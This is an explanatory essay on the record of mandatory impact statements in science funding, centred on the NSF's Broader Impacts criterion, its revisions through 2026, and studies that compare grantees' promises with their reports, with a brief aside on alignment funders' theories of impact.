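# The track record of mandatory impact statements in science funding

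## What an impact requirement asks and what it is for

An impact requirement makes research funding depend on stating or showing impact, which means an effect of research outside the academic world, such as on health, industry, policy or public understanding. Much of the later debate stems from a rule introduced in 1997, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, began to judge proposals on Intellectual Merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and Broader Impacts (its potential to benefit society). Funders in the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union have their own rules. Some are ex ante, meaning that before the research starts, the applicant writes an impact statement describing the impact the project may have. Others are ex post, meaning that universities submit evidence of impact that has already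 occurred.

Funders differ on what counts as impact. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, counted only effects "beyond academia" in its 2014 round. Adam, Ovseiko and colleagues (2018) quote that definition in *ISRIA statement*, a set of guidelines for assessing research impact. The NSF's criterion is wider. CSID, a research centre at the University of North Texas, reproduces the questions that came with it in *NSF broader impacts criterion*. They cover teaching, participation by underrepresented groups and research facilities, as well as benefits to society at large. A plan to train graduate students can therefore count as a broader impact even if its benefits stay mostly inside science.

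### The funder's problem

A public funder pays for public benefit and gives the money to people who understand the work far better than its own officials do. In *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996), David Guston asked how nonscientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. Principal-agent theory concerns delegation, in which a principal who has money but lacks a skill engages an agent who has it. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes two ways this goes wrong. In adverse selection, the principal knows too little about the candidates to pick the best one, as when a funder cannot tell which project is likely to prove useful. In moral hazard, the principal cannot tell whether the agent, once hired, is really trying, as when a funder cannot easily see after the award whether the grantee cares about use at all.

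Asking applicants may be a good way to learn what they know and the agency does not, but much of the relevant knowledge does not exist yet. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes grants as upfront payments without goals that could be written into a contract. Patents and prizes, by contrast, reward finished work that judges can examine. When a grant is awarded, neither the agency nor the researcher can foresee whether years of work will lead to a discovery, or whether the discovery will matter outside science. Applicants asked to predict this can only guess, and their funding may depend on the guess.

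Carnehl and colleagues open with an early case from 1609, when Galileo wrote to the Doge of Venice to present "a new invention of a telescope" that would bring the Doge extraordinary benefit. Others had invented the telescope, and Galileo had improved it. He also hinted that the Doge could control its spread, although well-off Venetians were already buying telescopes as toys. The letter helped Galileo get a raise and tenure at Padua. Within months he had used his telescope to discover four moons of Jupiter. The Doge's support proved very valuable to science, but for reasons almost unrelated to the benefit Galileo had promised.

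The opposite failure also happens, when researchers see a use for their work but other people do not believe them. *Funding Science in an Uncertain World* (2024) recounts how Drew Weissman and Katalin Karikó believed in messenger RNA as a carrier of instructions when most molecular biologists thought it impractical for vaccines because it degrades so fast. They had little funding, and spent seven years working out how to inject it without provoking a harmful immune response. Applicants can state such a conviction in a paragraph of an application without giving a sceptical reader any reason to share it.

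Funders keep asking for impact statements partly because the alternatives are unattractive. Braun and Guston summarise a game that van der Meulen published in 1998, in which the funder either trusts or monitors and the scientist either complies or does not. A trusted scientist is tempted to stop complying, which makes monitoring worthwhile, but once the scientist complies, the monitoring is a waste of money. No pair of choices is stable unless the two sides deal with each other over the long term. An impact statement is a form of monitoring that takes the funder little effort, since the applicant writes it, but it is weak because it records the applicant's intention at the moment when they most want to please.

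Agencies such as the NSF act on behalf of legislators in dealing with scientists, but legislators may suspect them of serving the scientists instead. Requiring impact statements lets an agency question applicants, and also gives it something to show the people who set its budget.

Private and public funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also pay for effects they cannot observe when they make an award. A funder may respond by asking for a theory of impact, a stated chain of steps from a research project to its intended benefit. This is an ex ante impact requirement under another name. Public science funders have collected such statements for nearly three decades, so alignment funders can look to their experience for evidence of how useful the statements are. They may need that evidence more than most funders, because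 the benefit they seek is often the prevention of an accident, which is hard to document afterwards.

### Four jobs

Adam and colleagues give four reasons for assessing impact: advocacy, accountability, analysis and allocation. Hill, in *The fifth A of assessing impact*, adds adjustment, which means collecting quick signals during a project to change course. *Measuring research impact in Australia's medical research institutes*, a literature review, lists eight categories. These lists cover reasons for measuring impact in general. A rule imposed on researchers has a narrower set of possible purposes: to select projects, to steer researchers toward useful work, to make them plan for the use of their results, and to account to the public. One rule may serve several of these purposes, but success at one is not evidence of success at another.

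A funder can use impact statements to choose between applications. This works only if the judgment of impact changes some decisions and has predictive validity, meaning that scores given before the research agree with results measured later. Predictive validity is hard to test because a funder normally follows only the projects it paid for, and most of those scored well. That leaves little data for the most important comparison, between high scorers and low scorers. A proper test would also trace what happened to the rejected projects, or would use cases where a funder supported proposals despite poor impact scores.

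An impact requirement can also steer researchers before they apply, if they choose different questions because they expect to have to justify them. Evidence of this would be a shift in topics that would not have happened without the rule. Impact statements cannot provide that evidence, because a researcher who changed topic may write the same paragraph as one who kept the old topic and justified it after the fact by attaching a benefit.

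Whether funders should want this effect is a separate dispute. Braun (2003) sees a basic paradox in funding policy, because policy-makers want the greatest public benefit without violating scientists' independence. Carnehl and colleagues cite theoretical work by Aghion and others in which it is efficient to leave scientists free in the early stages of research, when commercial value is most uncertain, even if some of them stray from commercially useful work. The NSF's leadership has moved some way toward that view. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promises opportunities for investigator-driven work "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives".

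**Planning for use.** This is a milder aim, in which the funder takes the project as given and wants the researcher to think early about who might use the results and how to reach them. There is some reason to expect this to help. Adam and colleagues report that case studies in health research, which followed the effects of individual pieces of work over 10 to 20 years, pointed to the value of engaging people outside academia during the research. But that finding concerns engagement itself, whereas the funder requires a written plan. Evidence is still needed that the requirement leads grantees to do things they would otherwise have skipped, and that those things increase use.

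**Accounting to the public.** In the Australian review, accountability was the most common objective of impact assessment. *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, calls for award portfolios that show taxpayers "what they are getting for their investment". An impact requirement would serve this purpose if it produced an accurate record of results, including failures, that outsiders could check.

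Accounting is easy to confuse with advocacy. *What funders are doing to assess the impact of their investments* describes an association of British medical charities that gathered examples of impact partly to champion the sector. A selection of successes serves that legitimate purpose well, but it would be a poor account because a reader could not work out from it how often research succeeds. Brauer, Björn and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Impact*, add that such exercises usually ignore harm done by research, so even a long list of benefits gives little indication of how the benefits compare with the harms.

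Accounting also does not obviously require a statement from every project. The National Science Board holds that everything the NSF funds should benefit the American people. This is compatible with Stone's promise if the benefit comes from the portfolio as a whole, as returns do for an investor who expects many holdings to fail. On that reading, the agency could report on its portfolio, and many applicants would not have to guess how their projects will benefit the public.

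The jobs can also interfere with each other. When a statement helps to win a grant, applicants write it to persuade, which makes it less useful as an honest account. Brauer and colleagues invoke Campbell's law: the more heavily people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it and the less it measures. I expect this problem to be worst where a lot of money depends on the statement, which is also where selection and steering are most likely to work.

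### Four types of requirement

Most requirements take one of four forms.

- A *scored criterion* enters the reviewers' rating of a proposal, either with its own mark or as part of an overall grade. It is the natural form for selection.
- An *attached plan* is a document that the applicant must supply in acceptable form. It can hold up an award without ranking one project above another, which suits planning better than selection.
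- An *impact case study* is a short, evidenced account of impact that has already occurred, submitted by a university for assessment. It comes too late to select the project it describes. It can serve accounting, and it can steer future work through the money attached.
- *Questions from a program manager*, an agency official who chooses projects, follows them and can stop them, differ from the other forms because the official can ask again. An applicant who gives a vague answer faces a follow-up, and a promise made at the start can come back at a later review.

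Large sums depend on case studies. Adam and colleagues put the weight of impact in the 2014 REF at 20%. Applied to about £1.6 billion of annual university funding, that is roughly £320 million a year.

| Country | System | Dates | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSF Broader Impacts | since 1997 | Scored criterion |
| United States | Heilmeier questions at DARPA, the defence department's agency for high-risk research | since the 1970s | Program manager's questions |
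| United Kingdom | Pathways to Impact, a two-page plan for the research councils | 2009 to March 2020 | Attached plan |
| United Kingdom | Research Excellence Framework | impact included since 2014 | Impact case study |
| Australia | National Interest Test for research grants | since 2018 | Attached statement |
| Australia | Engagement and Impact Assessment | 2018 | Impact case study |
| European Union | Impact criterion in Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe | 2014–2020 and 2021–2027 | Scored criterion |

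### What each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence for claims about these systems varies widely in strength. The types of evidence below run from weak to strong for showing that a requirement caused something. The order changes for other purposes. For example, the best available way to check whether applicants write boilerplate, text so general that it could move to another proposal unchanged, is to read the statements and count how many contain it.

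Counts of text show how many applicants mention schools or industry, how specific their statements are, and how much the statements repeat one another, but not what applicants believed or later did.

Interviews can reveal motives, including embarrassing ones. A researcher who admits to inflating a claim shows that this happens, but a few dozen interviews cannot establish how common it is, particularly if the people with the strongest feelings were the ones who agreed to talk.

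Surveys are better for measuring how common a practice is, though low response rates and badly framed questions are the usual problems. In a staff survey that the National Science Board (2025) published, 61% of NSF respondents said they gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two criteria equally and 5% gave more weight to Broader Impacts. This is decent evidence of how staff see their own practice, but it cannot show whether the NSF would have funded different projects if staff had weighed the criteria differently.

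*Comparison of promises with reports* checks the proposal against the grantee's final report and can reveal promises that the report leaves out. Its weakness is that the same person writes both documents, often while hoping for another grant. Even a kept promise may describe something the researcher would have done anyway.

*Before-and-after comparison* looks for a change when a rule starts or stops. It is the first method on this list that bears directly on cause, though other things change at the same time. In 1993, four years before the NSF adopted its two criteria, Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which made US agencies report on their results. Either, both or neither could have contributed to a drift toward practical topics in American science over that decade.

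All of these methods work less well when the outcome is impact itself. Adam and colleagues list the standard difficulties, including the long delay before impact appears, the problem of crediting one project with a result that many contributed to, and the need to estimate what would have happened without the research. A study of impact requirements must also estimate what would have happened to the same research without the requirement.

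A *control group* of researchers who did not face the rule would supply it, but such groups are rare, mainly because a funder usually changes its rules for all applicants on the same day. No funder in the table appears to have used a lottery to decide which applicants would face its requirement. Researchers can look for a substitute comparison group at another funder or in another country. The four countries in Brauer and colleagues' paper are promising for this purpose, since they range from the UK, which adopted national impact assessment early, to Finland, which has no structured assessment. But the eight authors relied on reflections on their own careers, so the paper does not test their conclusion that impact assessment is changing the basic logic of research, which remains a hypothesis worth testing.

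The NSF may soon produce better evidence on grantmaking in general. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio*, the agency said in August 2026 that it plans structured experiments in proposal design, award duration, review methods and funding speed. It intends to judge these experiments by the quality and ambition of the scientific results. MeriTalk mentions no plan to vary the Broader Impacts criterion or measure effects outside science.

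## How the NSF worded and enforced its Broader Impacts criterion

The NSF judged proposals for decades before it had a criterion called Broader Impacts. According to the National Science Board's timeline, the agency began with one criterion in 1951 and had five by 1967. Under the 1967 rules, reviewers considered a project's potential applications only when they could not separate two proposals on scientific grounds. The NSF expanded the list to eleven criteria in 1974 and cut it to four in 1981: the competence of the researchers, the intrinsic merit of the research, its utility or relevance, and its effect on the infrastructure of science and engineering, meaning its people, equipment and institutions.

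Utility therefore had a line of its own in 1981. Good training for students was no answer to a question about utility, because training belonged under infrastructure. The 1997 reform, which a joint task force of the Board and the agency had prepared since 1995, removed that separation. It gathered competence and intrinsic merit under Intellectual Merit, and put utility and infrastructure together under Broader Impacts. Five questions came with the new criterion:

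1. Does the project promote teaching, training and learning while advancing discovery?
2. Does it broaden the participation of underrepresented groups?
3. Does it improve the infrastructure for research and education, such as facilities, networks and partnerships?
4. Will the researchers disseminate the results broadly?
5. What may be the benefits to society?

The NSF offered these five questions as suggestions and did not expect every proposal to address them all. An applicant could therefore skip the fifth, the only one that asked directly about benefits outside research and education. A mathematician could write that the grant would support two doctoral students and that the results would appear in journals and at conferences. This might be true and worth paying for, but it would not tell the NSF who outside mathematics might use the results. Much of it would also have happened without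 the criterion, since mathematicians train students and publish papers anyway.

Applicants could also promise benefits unrelated to their research. Almost any project can include a visit to a local school, so promising a visit gives reviewers no reason to think that this project would benefit society more than another.

There is a decent case for the latitude, since requiring everyone to answer the fifth question would have produced a lot of guesses. A researcher can at least deliver a promised summer workshop, and the agency can check that it happened. But a new vaccine and a summer workshop could both satisfy the criterion, so whether a proposal had satisfied it was little guide to the use of the research.

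### Return without review

At first the NSF had few ways to make applicants take the criterion seriously, and a 2001 study of NSF reviews found that reviewers' attention to it was uneven. From October 2002, the agency returned proposals without review if their one-page project summary did not address both criteria separately. In 2005 it returned 325 proposals (1.14%) for ignoring Broader Impacts.

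That small share suggests that within three years nearly all applicants had learned to include the required text, but it doesn't show that the text was good. Staff apply the rule before experts read the proposal, and they need only check whether the applicant has addressed the criterion. An applicant who writes that the project "will train graduate students and benefit society" passes, as does one who has spent a month arranging a partnership with a hospital. Leaving the paragraph out guarantees rejection, while reviewers decide how much to penalize a vague one and may not penalize it at all. Applicants with limited time therefore have a strong reason to include a statement but much less reason to make it specific.

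A stricter check would have been hard to run. To return a proposal for a weak impact statement, staff would have had to judge the statement's quality without outside reviewers, and applicants would have had good grounds to complain. The number of proposals is another obstacle. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports more than 43,000 new proposals a year, for about 8,300 awards, and estimates that each takes an average of 120 hours to prepare. Staff can check that many proposals for a missing statement, but they could not investigate whether each statement was plausible.

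In 2007 the NSF also published examples of suitable activities to help applicants, arranged under the five questions. Applicants could bring their research into teaching, work with students from underrepresented groups, form partnerships with museums, supply information to policy-makers or explain how others might apply the results. The agency noted that the list was not exhaustive and that no example would suit every proposal. The list was useful to scientists who had never thought about broader impacts, but it also gave every applicant the same suggestions, many of which could be added to a finished project plan without changing the research.

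### Congress and the 2013 revision

By the end of the decade, according to *NSF and Public Accountability* (2011), scientists had grown more comfortable with the criterion, "with some grumbling". They still disagreed about what counted as a broader impact and how to balance it against Intellectual Merit. In May 2010 the NSF announced a review of both criteria.

Before the review had finished, Congress passed the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which directed the NSF to apply the Broader Impacts criterion to achieve a list of goals: economic competitiveness, a globally competitive technical workforce, participation by women and underrepresented minorities, partnerships between universities and industry, better school and undergraduate teaching, public scientific literacy, and national security. The 1997 questions had asked about benefits to society without specifying any. The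 Act set these goals for the agency as a whole, and no single project had to serve all of them.

The Board's task force published draft criteria in June 2011. According to AstroBetter's *Revised NSF Merit Review Criteria* (2011), a post on a blog for astronomers, 5,100 people had given their views by then. Under the draft, reviewers would have asked which national goal a project addressed, from a list close to the one in the act. Applicants would have lost some of their old latitude, because they would have had to choose a goal and defend the choice. The final version dropped the list from the criteria and referred instead to "specific, desired societal outcomes", which it left applicants to specify.

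Opinions differed on how much the revision had changed. AstroBetter described even the draft criteria as "actually the same" as the old ones in clearer words. The task force concluded that the two criteria remained appropriate, and the NSF later described its changes as "certain revisions and clarifications". Richards's *Merit Review Under Review* presented them as an attempt to deal with a "murky notion". The revised rules changed more than the wording when they took effect in January 2013.

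| Part of the rule | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Five suggested questions in place of a definition | The potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired societal outcomes |
| Required text | A statement in the summary and discussion somewhere in the project description | A statement in the summary and a separate section of the project description |
| Review questions | Different questions for each criterion | The same five for both: potential, originality, soundness of the plan, qualifications and resources |
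| Reporting | No separate account of broader impacts from earlier awards | Applicants with earlier NSF awards describe the results under each criterion; project reports cover broader impacts activities |

The review questions were probably the most important change. Under the 1997 wording, a reviewer could be satisfied if a project touched on education or participation. From 2013 the reviewer also had to ask whether the broader impacts plan was well reasoned, whether it included a way to assess success, and whether the team had the qualifications and money to carry it out. Reviewers had always asked these questions about the science.

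Under the reporting rule, a researcher who applied again would have to describe what had come of the broader impacts promised in the earlier award, and reviewers would read that description alongside the new promises. The NSF cannot enforce the rule against researchers who do not apply again.

The 2013 principles still allowed a project to achieve broader impacts through the research itself, through activities directly related to it, or through complementary activities that the project supports. *About Broader Impacts*, a university's guide for applicants, gives a workshop for high school students on the research topic as an example of a complementary activity. So a mathematician with a sensible plan for such a workshop did not have to say how the theorem might be used.

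The principles also stated that evaluating a small activity in isolation was unlikely to be meaningful, and that assessment might work better across many projects. This is a reasonable view of an activity such as a workshop for thirty pupils. It also meant that grantees had to account for carrying out and documenting the activity, while the agency was left to assess its effect on society.

Some universities responded by hiring people who help researchers plan and document this work. The NSF has paid for some of this support, including $5.2 million, according to *About Broader Impacts*, for the Center for Advancing Research Impact in Society at the University of Missouri, which works with scientists and specialists in public engagement. In 2021 the Board passed resolutions to prepare reviewers better and to put experts in broader impacts on the outside panels that examine how NSF programs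 make decisions.

The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act of 2017 requires the NSF to keep both criteria as the basis for evaluating proposals, though the agency may add others. The act also revised the list of goals, which now has seven items, including the newly added health and welfare. The earlier act had asked the NSF to achieve the goals, but the 2017 act changed the criterion's aim to "identify and demonstrate" a project's support for them. This is a more realistic demand, since reviewers can identify a project's connection to public health but cannot improve public health by scoring a proposal.

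The criterion's meaning was still unsettled after scientists had worked under it for 27 years. NSF (2024) asked the public whether its three principles, two criteria and five review questions were clear, and particularly invited comments on Broader Impacts.

### The 2025 priorities and the terminated awards

In April 2025 the NSF published a statement of priorities that restricted activities to broaden participation in science, one of the most familiar ways to satisfy the Broader Impacts criterion. These activities had to create opportunities for all Americans and could not favour some groups at the expense of others. The agency also announced that it would terminate awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation.

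This left the criterion's definition unchanged, although UC Davis' *NSF Update*, written for the university's own applicants, describes it as an update to the criterion. *Merit Review* (2025), a December blog post, still quotes the 2013 wording about benefits to society and desired outcomes. The participation of women and underrepresented groups also remained on the statutory list, which the agency could not repeal. The NSF changed which activities it would accept as ways to pursue that goal. UC Davis advised applicants to keep designing programs to broaden participation, but to base them on characteristics that anti-discrimination law does not protect, which rules out selection by race or sex.

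The terminations affected research already under way. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the administration had rescinded thousands of grants that the NSF had already approved. The legal basis was in general federal rules. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 American biological and biomedical societies, explains that these rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves its program goals or priorities, if the award's terms allow it.

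The public statements indicate that activities researchers had proposed under the Broader Impacts criterion came within the scope of a policy that the NSF enforced by terminating grants. They do not establish whether officials searched the Broader Impacts sections for awards to cancel. This is plausible, because the April statement covered activities undertaken to meet the criterion, and a chemistry project with a mentoring scheme for minority students might have had nothing else in it that conflicted with the new priorities. But the statement also covered research topics, so the NSF could have cancelled a study of misinformation because of its subject, whatever the researcher had promised under Broader Impacts. The number of rescinded grants does not distinguish between these cases. Doing so would require knowing the agency's selection method or comparing the terminated awards with similar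 awards that survived.

Since 2013 the NSF's rules had rewarded specific plans, but a specific plan to recruit students from a particular group became a liability when the priorities changed. Applicants who expect priorities to change again have a new reason to be vague, because a vague sentence about training the next generation did not become a liability.

### The Board's 2025 report and what followed

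On December 17, 2025, the Board's Commission on Merit Review issued *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*, its report on the first review of the criteria since 2011 (Seger, 2026). The Commission found both criteria appropriate and recommended keeping them, but also recommended that the NSF "pursue" renaming the second one "Societal Benefits". It may have chosen the cautious word "pursue" because Congress wrote the present name into law.

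The new name would be clearer to outsiders and would make a plan whose benefits stay within science look more out of place, but it would not by itself prevent anyone from submitting one. The report's other proposals deal more directly with how the criterion works. The National Science Board wants refined definitions of both criteria, after a survey in which only 53% of NSF staff found it clear how to assess Broader Impacts. It also wants more emphasis on the goals in the statute, and its *Policy Recommendations* single out economic competitiveness and national security. NSF (2025) adds that the Board wants more reviewers from industry and venture capital.

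The Board's draft policy also proposes managing awards as a portfolio for the whole agency. Together, the awards would cover the full range of both criteria, with suitable measures for single projects and for portfolios. This develops the 2013 idea that the NSF should look for societal effects across many grants, but a mathematician working on a theorem with no foreseeable use would still have to write a Broader Impacts section.

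The Association of Science and Technology Centers (ASTC) wants the NSF to go beyond better guidance and score the two criteria separately, so that Broader Impacts becomes an equal part of the review in practice. The Board's six recommendations do not include separate scores. Scoring the criteria separately would at least leave a record of proposals that the agency funded despite a poor mark for impact, which a single overall rating can hide.

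The NSF has adopted little of this so far. The Board planned to work with the agency on implementation during 2026. In February the NSF's chief management officer told the Board that the agency would start with its conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers, because it was struggling to find reviewers in small and fast-moving fields. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, also reports a target of giving 75% of applicants a decision within six months. The NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier. None of the changes Cobb describes concerned the wording of Broader Impacts.

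On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, as the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026) reported. The Board sets NSF policy and had proposed a new policy four months earlier. The White House told NPR that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had raised doubts about whether people the Senate had not confirmed could exercise the Board's powers.

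Meanwhile, NSF was for separate reasons revising its guide for applicants. According to its *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1*, the agency deferred a planned new edition because an executive order required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise the rules for all federal grants. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement, the Guidance on Financial Assistance. Staff built the draft from a version of the old guide that had gone out for comment in December 2024, a year before the Board's report, and added some of OMB's proposed revisions (NSF, 2026).

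Those revisions could have affected impact requirements more than any change of name. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that they would give political appointees the power to approve awards and let agencies terminate active grants at any time based on agency priorities. A researcher's plan for benefiting society would then have to satisfy the reviewers at the start and the agency's current leadership for as long as the grant lasted.

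The NSF received more than 3,200 comments on its draft, and in late October it removed the provisions tied to OMB's unfinished rule. Knott (2026) notes in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that the agency will reconsider those provisions once OMB issues its regulations, and that Congress has barred OMB from further action on the rule until December 11. The revised draft no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a ground for termination. FASEB welcomed the deletion but pointed out that the draft still refers to the federal rules that allow such terminations, so they remain possible.

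FASEB also thanked the NSF for reaffirming its established merit review process. Comments on the revised draft were due November 27, 2026, and the agency aims to issue the final guidance by the middle of the fiscal year that began in October. Until then, the 2024 guide and its supplements remain in force, and applicants still write a section headed "Broader Impacts".

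## What NSF applicants promised and what they later reported

The NSF gave applicants a wide choice of broader impacts, but outsiders have had trouble finding out what they chose. The agency keeps proposals confidential, and in the 2000s it kept grantees' reports confidential too. It does publish a short abstract of each award, so most studies of the criterion cover only the promises in successful applicants' abstracts.

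### Claiming a use and planning for one

Roberts (2009), in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research*, made the first such count from public summaries of 294 three-year grants that the NSF awarded between October 2006 and September 2008. She drew 42 at random from each of six directorates, the NSF's main divisions by field, and 42 from its Office of Polar Programs. She sampled only summaries that used some form of the phrase "broader impact", because she wanted researchers who had paid attention to the criterion. Half of the summaries in the geosciences used the phrase, but only 10% of those in mathematics and the physical sciences did. Her figures therefore probably overstate how well NSF grantees as a whole addressed the criterion.

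Roberts separated benefits for science from benefits for society. Under science she put training, research infrastructure, collaboration between universities, broadening participation, and outreach to schools, which she saw as a way to recruit future scientists. Under society she put claims that the results could help with policy, industry or a real-world problem, and plans to take the results to people outside universities or to work with potential users. A promise to improve understanding of climate change did not count as a social benefit unless the summary explained how someone could use that understanding.

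Of the 294 summaries, 89% proposed benefits for science, 77% mentioned training, 43% claimed a potential benefit to society, and 37% proposed dissemination beyond scholars, including partnerships with users. Almost a third (31%) proposed only benefits for science. Nine summaries listed advancing fundamental knowledge as a broader impact, although that belongs under Intellectual Merit.

Roberts wanted to know whether the 43% meant what they wrote. In "use-inspired" research, a practical problem helps shape the question. In "use-justified" research, the scientist follows curiosity and adds a use to satisfy the funder. Roberts reasoned that if most claims of social benefit came from use-inspired researchers, the people making those claims should be more likely than others to plan to reach users.

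Researchers who claimed a benefit were no more likely to have a plan for dissemination. Only 14% of the summaries contained both a claimed benefit and a plan. The reported percentages imply that about a third of the researchers who claimed a benefit had a plan, compared with about two-fifths of those who claimed none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is fairly good evidence that a claim of social benefit in an NSF summary was a poor guide to whether the researcher intended to act on it. Roberts points out that claiming a use is the easiest way to satisfy the criterion, because it is the only broader impact that requires no action. She also cites a 2001 study by Landry and colleagues, which found that dissemination predicted whether anyone used researchers' results, but attention to users' needs did not. A funder that wants research to be used should therefore care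 more about the 37% than about the 43%.

Roberts's result is weaker evidence that researchers had added the benefits after the fact, partly because fields differ in what they consider safe to write. Fewer than one in five biology summaries claimed a social benefit, but 52% proposed dissemination. Polar researchers also claimed few benefits, and 55% proposed dissemination. Engineers and economists claimed benefits about 70% of the time, though few engineers planned to reach users. Roberts suggests that biologists may have avoided mentioning health for fear that reviewers would send them to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and that polar scientists may have avoided the politics of climate change. If she is right, some of the researchers most motivated by practical uses were in the group that claimed no benefit.

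Roberts also compared researchers within each field, which avoids some of this problem. She again found no difference, except in mathematics and the physical sciences, where nobody who planned dissemination also claimed a benefit. But with 42 summaries per field, she could have detected only a very large difference.

Researchers may also sincerely believe their work has a use and still plan no outreach, perhaps because their departments would not reward it. In engineering, a company can learn of a result by reading the journal article or hiring the student who did the work, but Roberts would not have coded either as dissemination.

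On a closer reading, Roberts judged that about half of the summaries with both a claimed benefit and a dissemination plan had a clear short-term application and an identified user. In a similar-sized sample with claims but no plan, fewer than a third had such an application. One project in the first group, on food insecurity among resettled African refugees, hired refugees as interviewers and planned to send its findings to resettlement agencies. Each group had only about 40 summaries and Roberts made the judgments herself, so this is only weak evidence that specific claims are more likely than vague ones to come with a plan.

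Roberts also compared her 43% with a 1986 survey in which 53% of NSF-funded researchers said their work had practical implications. She took this as a sign that the 1997 criterion had not led more researchers to discuss uses. The comparison is weak evidence, since researchers in the survey were asked what they believed and the summaries contain only what they chose to write.

### What the abstracts leave out

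*How broad are our broader impacts?* (Nadkarni and Stasch, 2013) examined abstracts for 296 research awards that the NSF's Ecosystem Studies Program made between 2000 and 2009. Only 65% contained any statement of broader impacts, and three awards covered all five of the NSF's suggested categories. Teaching and training made up 37% of the activities, benefits to society 13% and broadening participation 11%. Students dominated the intended audiences. Managers of land and natural resources made up 5% and policy-makers 2%, although these groups decide how to use ecological resources.

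At face value, the 65% means a third of successful applicants ignored a compulsory criterion. Watts, George and Levey (2015) had access to the confidential files and used them to check this in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*. They compared the abstracts with the full proposals, which they found for 280 of the same 296 awards.

| | Public abstracts | Full proposals |
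|---|---|---|
| At least one broader impacts activity | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| Activities in all five categories | 1.1% | 23.6% |
| Broadening participation, as a share of all activities | 11% | 12.3% |

The proposals contained about two and a half times as many broader-impact activities as the abstracts, so most of the apparent neglect was in the abstracts. An abstract has room for only three to five lines on broader impacts, according to Nadkarni and Stasch, and it serves mainly to describe the science. The NSF has the final say on the text, but Watts and colleagues think researchers leave out their broader impacts when they draft it.

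Roberts's 37% for dissemination therefore probably underestimates what her researchers had proposed, though a ratio from ecosystem science can't be used to correct a figure for engineering. The mix of categories was similar in abstracts and proposals, so abstracts are a decent guide to which activities are common. But they don't reliably show which activities occur together in one proposal, and Roberts's test depended on that. A researcher who used two of the abstract's available lines to claim a benefit had less room to mention a plan for reaching users, even if the full proposal described one.

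Apparent progress over time may be misleading for the same reason. Nadkarni and Stasch found broader impacts statements in 50% of abstracts for expired awards and 85% for active ones, and took this as a sign of growing attention to the criterion. But nearly all the proposals from that decade contained them, so most of the increase must have come from changes in what people put in the abstracts.

In *Opportunities for impact*, Kamenetzky (2012) compared 360 abstracts of funded projects in biology, engineering, and mathematics and the physical sciences. She found that what researchers proposed differed by field, and attributed this to scientific culture. Her explanation is plausible and fits Roberts's contrast between biologists and engineers. But some of the differences could come from how each field writes abstracts, since use of the phrase "broader impact" varied fivefold in Roberts's data.

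Full proposals were longer and more thorough than the abstracts, but they too mostly offered familiar academic work. Wiley's *Doing broader impacts*, a master's-style close reading of 87 proposals, found that researchers mainly promised activities already intrinsic to their jobs as university teachers. Watts and colleagues also found that most activities were existing parts of research, particularly teaching.

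### From the proposal to the report

Watts and colleagues also followed proposals from submission to reporting, which outsiders could not do. They sampled 316 proposals to the NSF's Division of Environmental Biology from 2000 to 2010, half of them funded. They recorded which of the five categories appeared in each proposal and which in the record of its review, usually a panel summary. For the 158 funded projects, they also read the latest annual report or the final report. The division's staff helped supply the documents, and the division paid for the article's publication.

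The funded proposals covered an average of 3.4 categories, slightly more than the 3.1 in the rejected ones. In every category, panel summaries mentioned fewer activities than the proposals contained. The summaries differed little between funded and rejected proposals, though they mentioned 12.5% more dissemination activities for funded proposals and 26.8% fewer activities meant to benefit society. The funded proposals also contained 16.7% fewer of the latter than the rejected ones.

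Promising to benefit society therefore gave applicants no obvious advantage in environmental biology. Watts and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have found this category ambiguous or unimportant. They also infer from the gaps in the summaries that broader impacts may have had limited influence on recommendations. This is a reasonable guess, but a panel may also say nothing about a sound plan because nobody objected to it. The comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants does not adjust for the quality of the science, so it cannot show how a better impact plan would have affected an applicant's chances.

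Grantees promised a total of 534 categories of activity in their funded proposals and reported 506, a surprisingly small shortfall. Almost all of it was in one category.

| Category | Promised in proposals | Described in reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broadening participation of underrepresented groups | 82 | 39 |
| The other four categories together | 452 | 467 |
| All five categories | 534 | 506 |

Grantees may have kept fewer than 95% of their promises, because in the totals a project that promised a museum exhibit and never mentioned it again could be offset by another that reported an exhibit it had never promised. Watts and colleagues found a considerable number of unpromised activities in infrastructure, dissemination and benefits to society. Some grantees evidently did more than they had proposed, or at least learned to describe more of their work as a broader impact.

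Watts and colleagues compared each promise with the report on the same project. When an activity appeared in both, they judged whether the reported version was larger than promised, equivalent or smaller, based on its scope or number of participants. They counted promises missing from the report as shortfalls and unpromised activities as extras. For broadening participation, 47 of the 82 promises (57%) were missing from the reports. That is more than the number of cases in which grantees reported any such activity, promised or not.

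The most likely explanation is that these promises are hard to keep. A researcher can put a dataset online alone but cannot recruit students who don't apply. Watts and colleagues give the example of summer field courses, which are hard for many students from underserved groups to attend because they need to earn money then. Watts and colleagues think most of the researchers meant well but planned badly.

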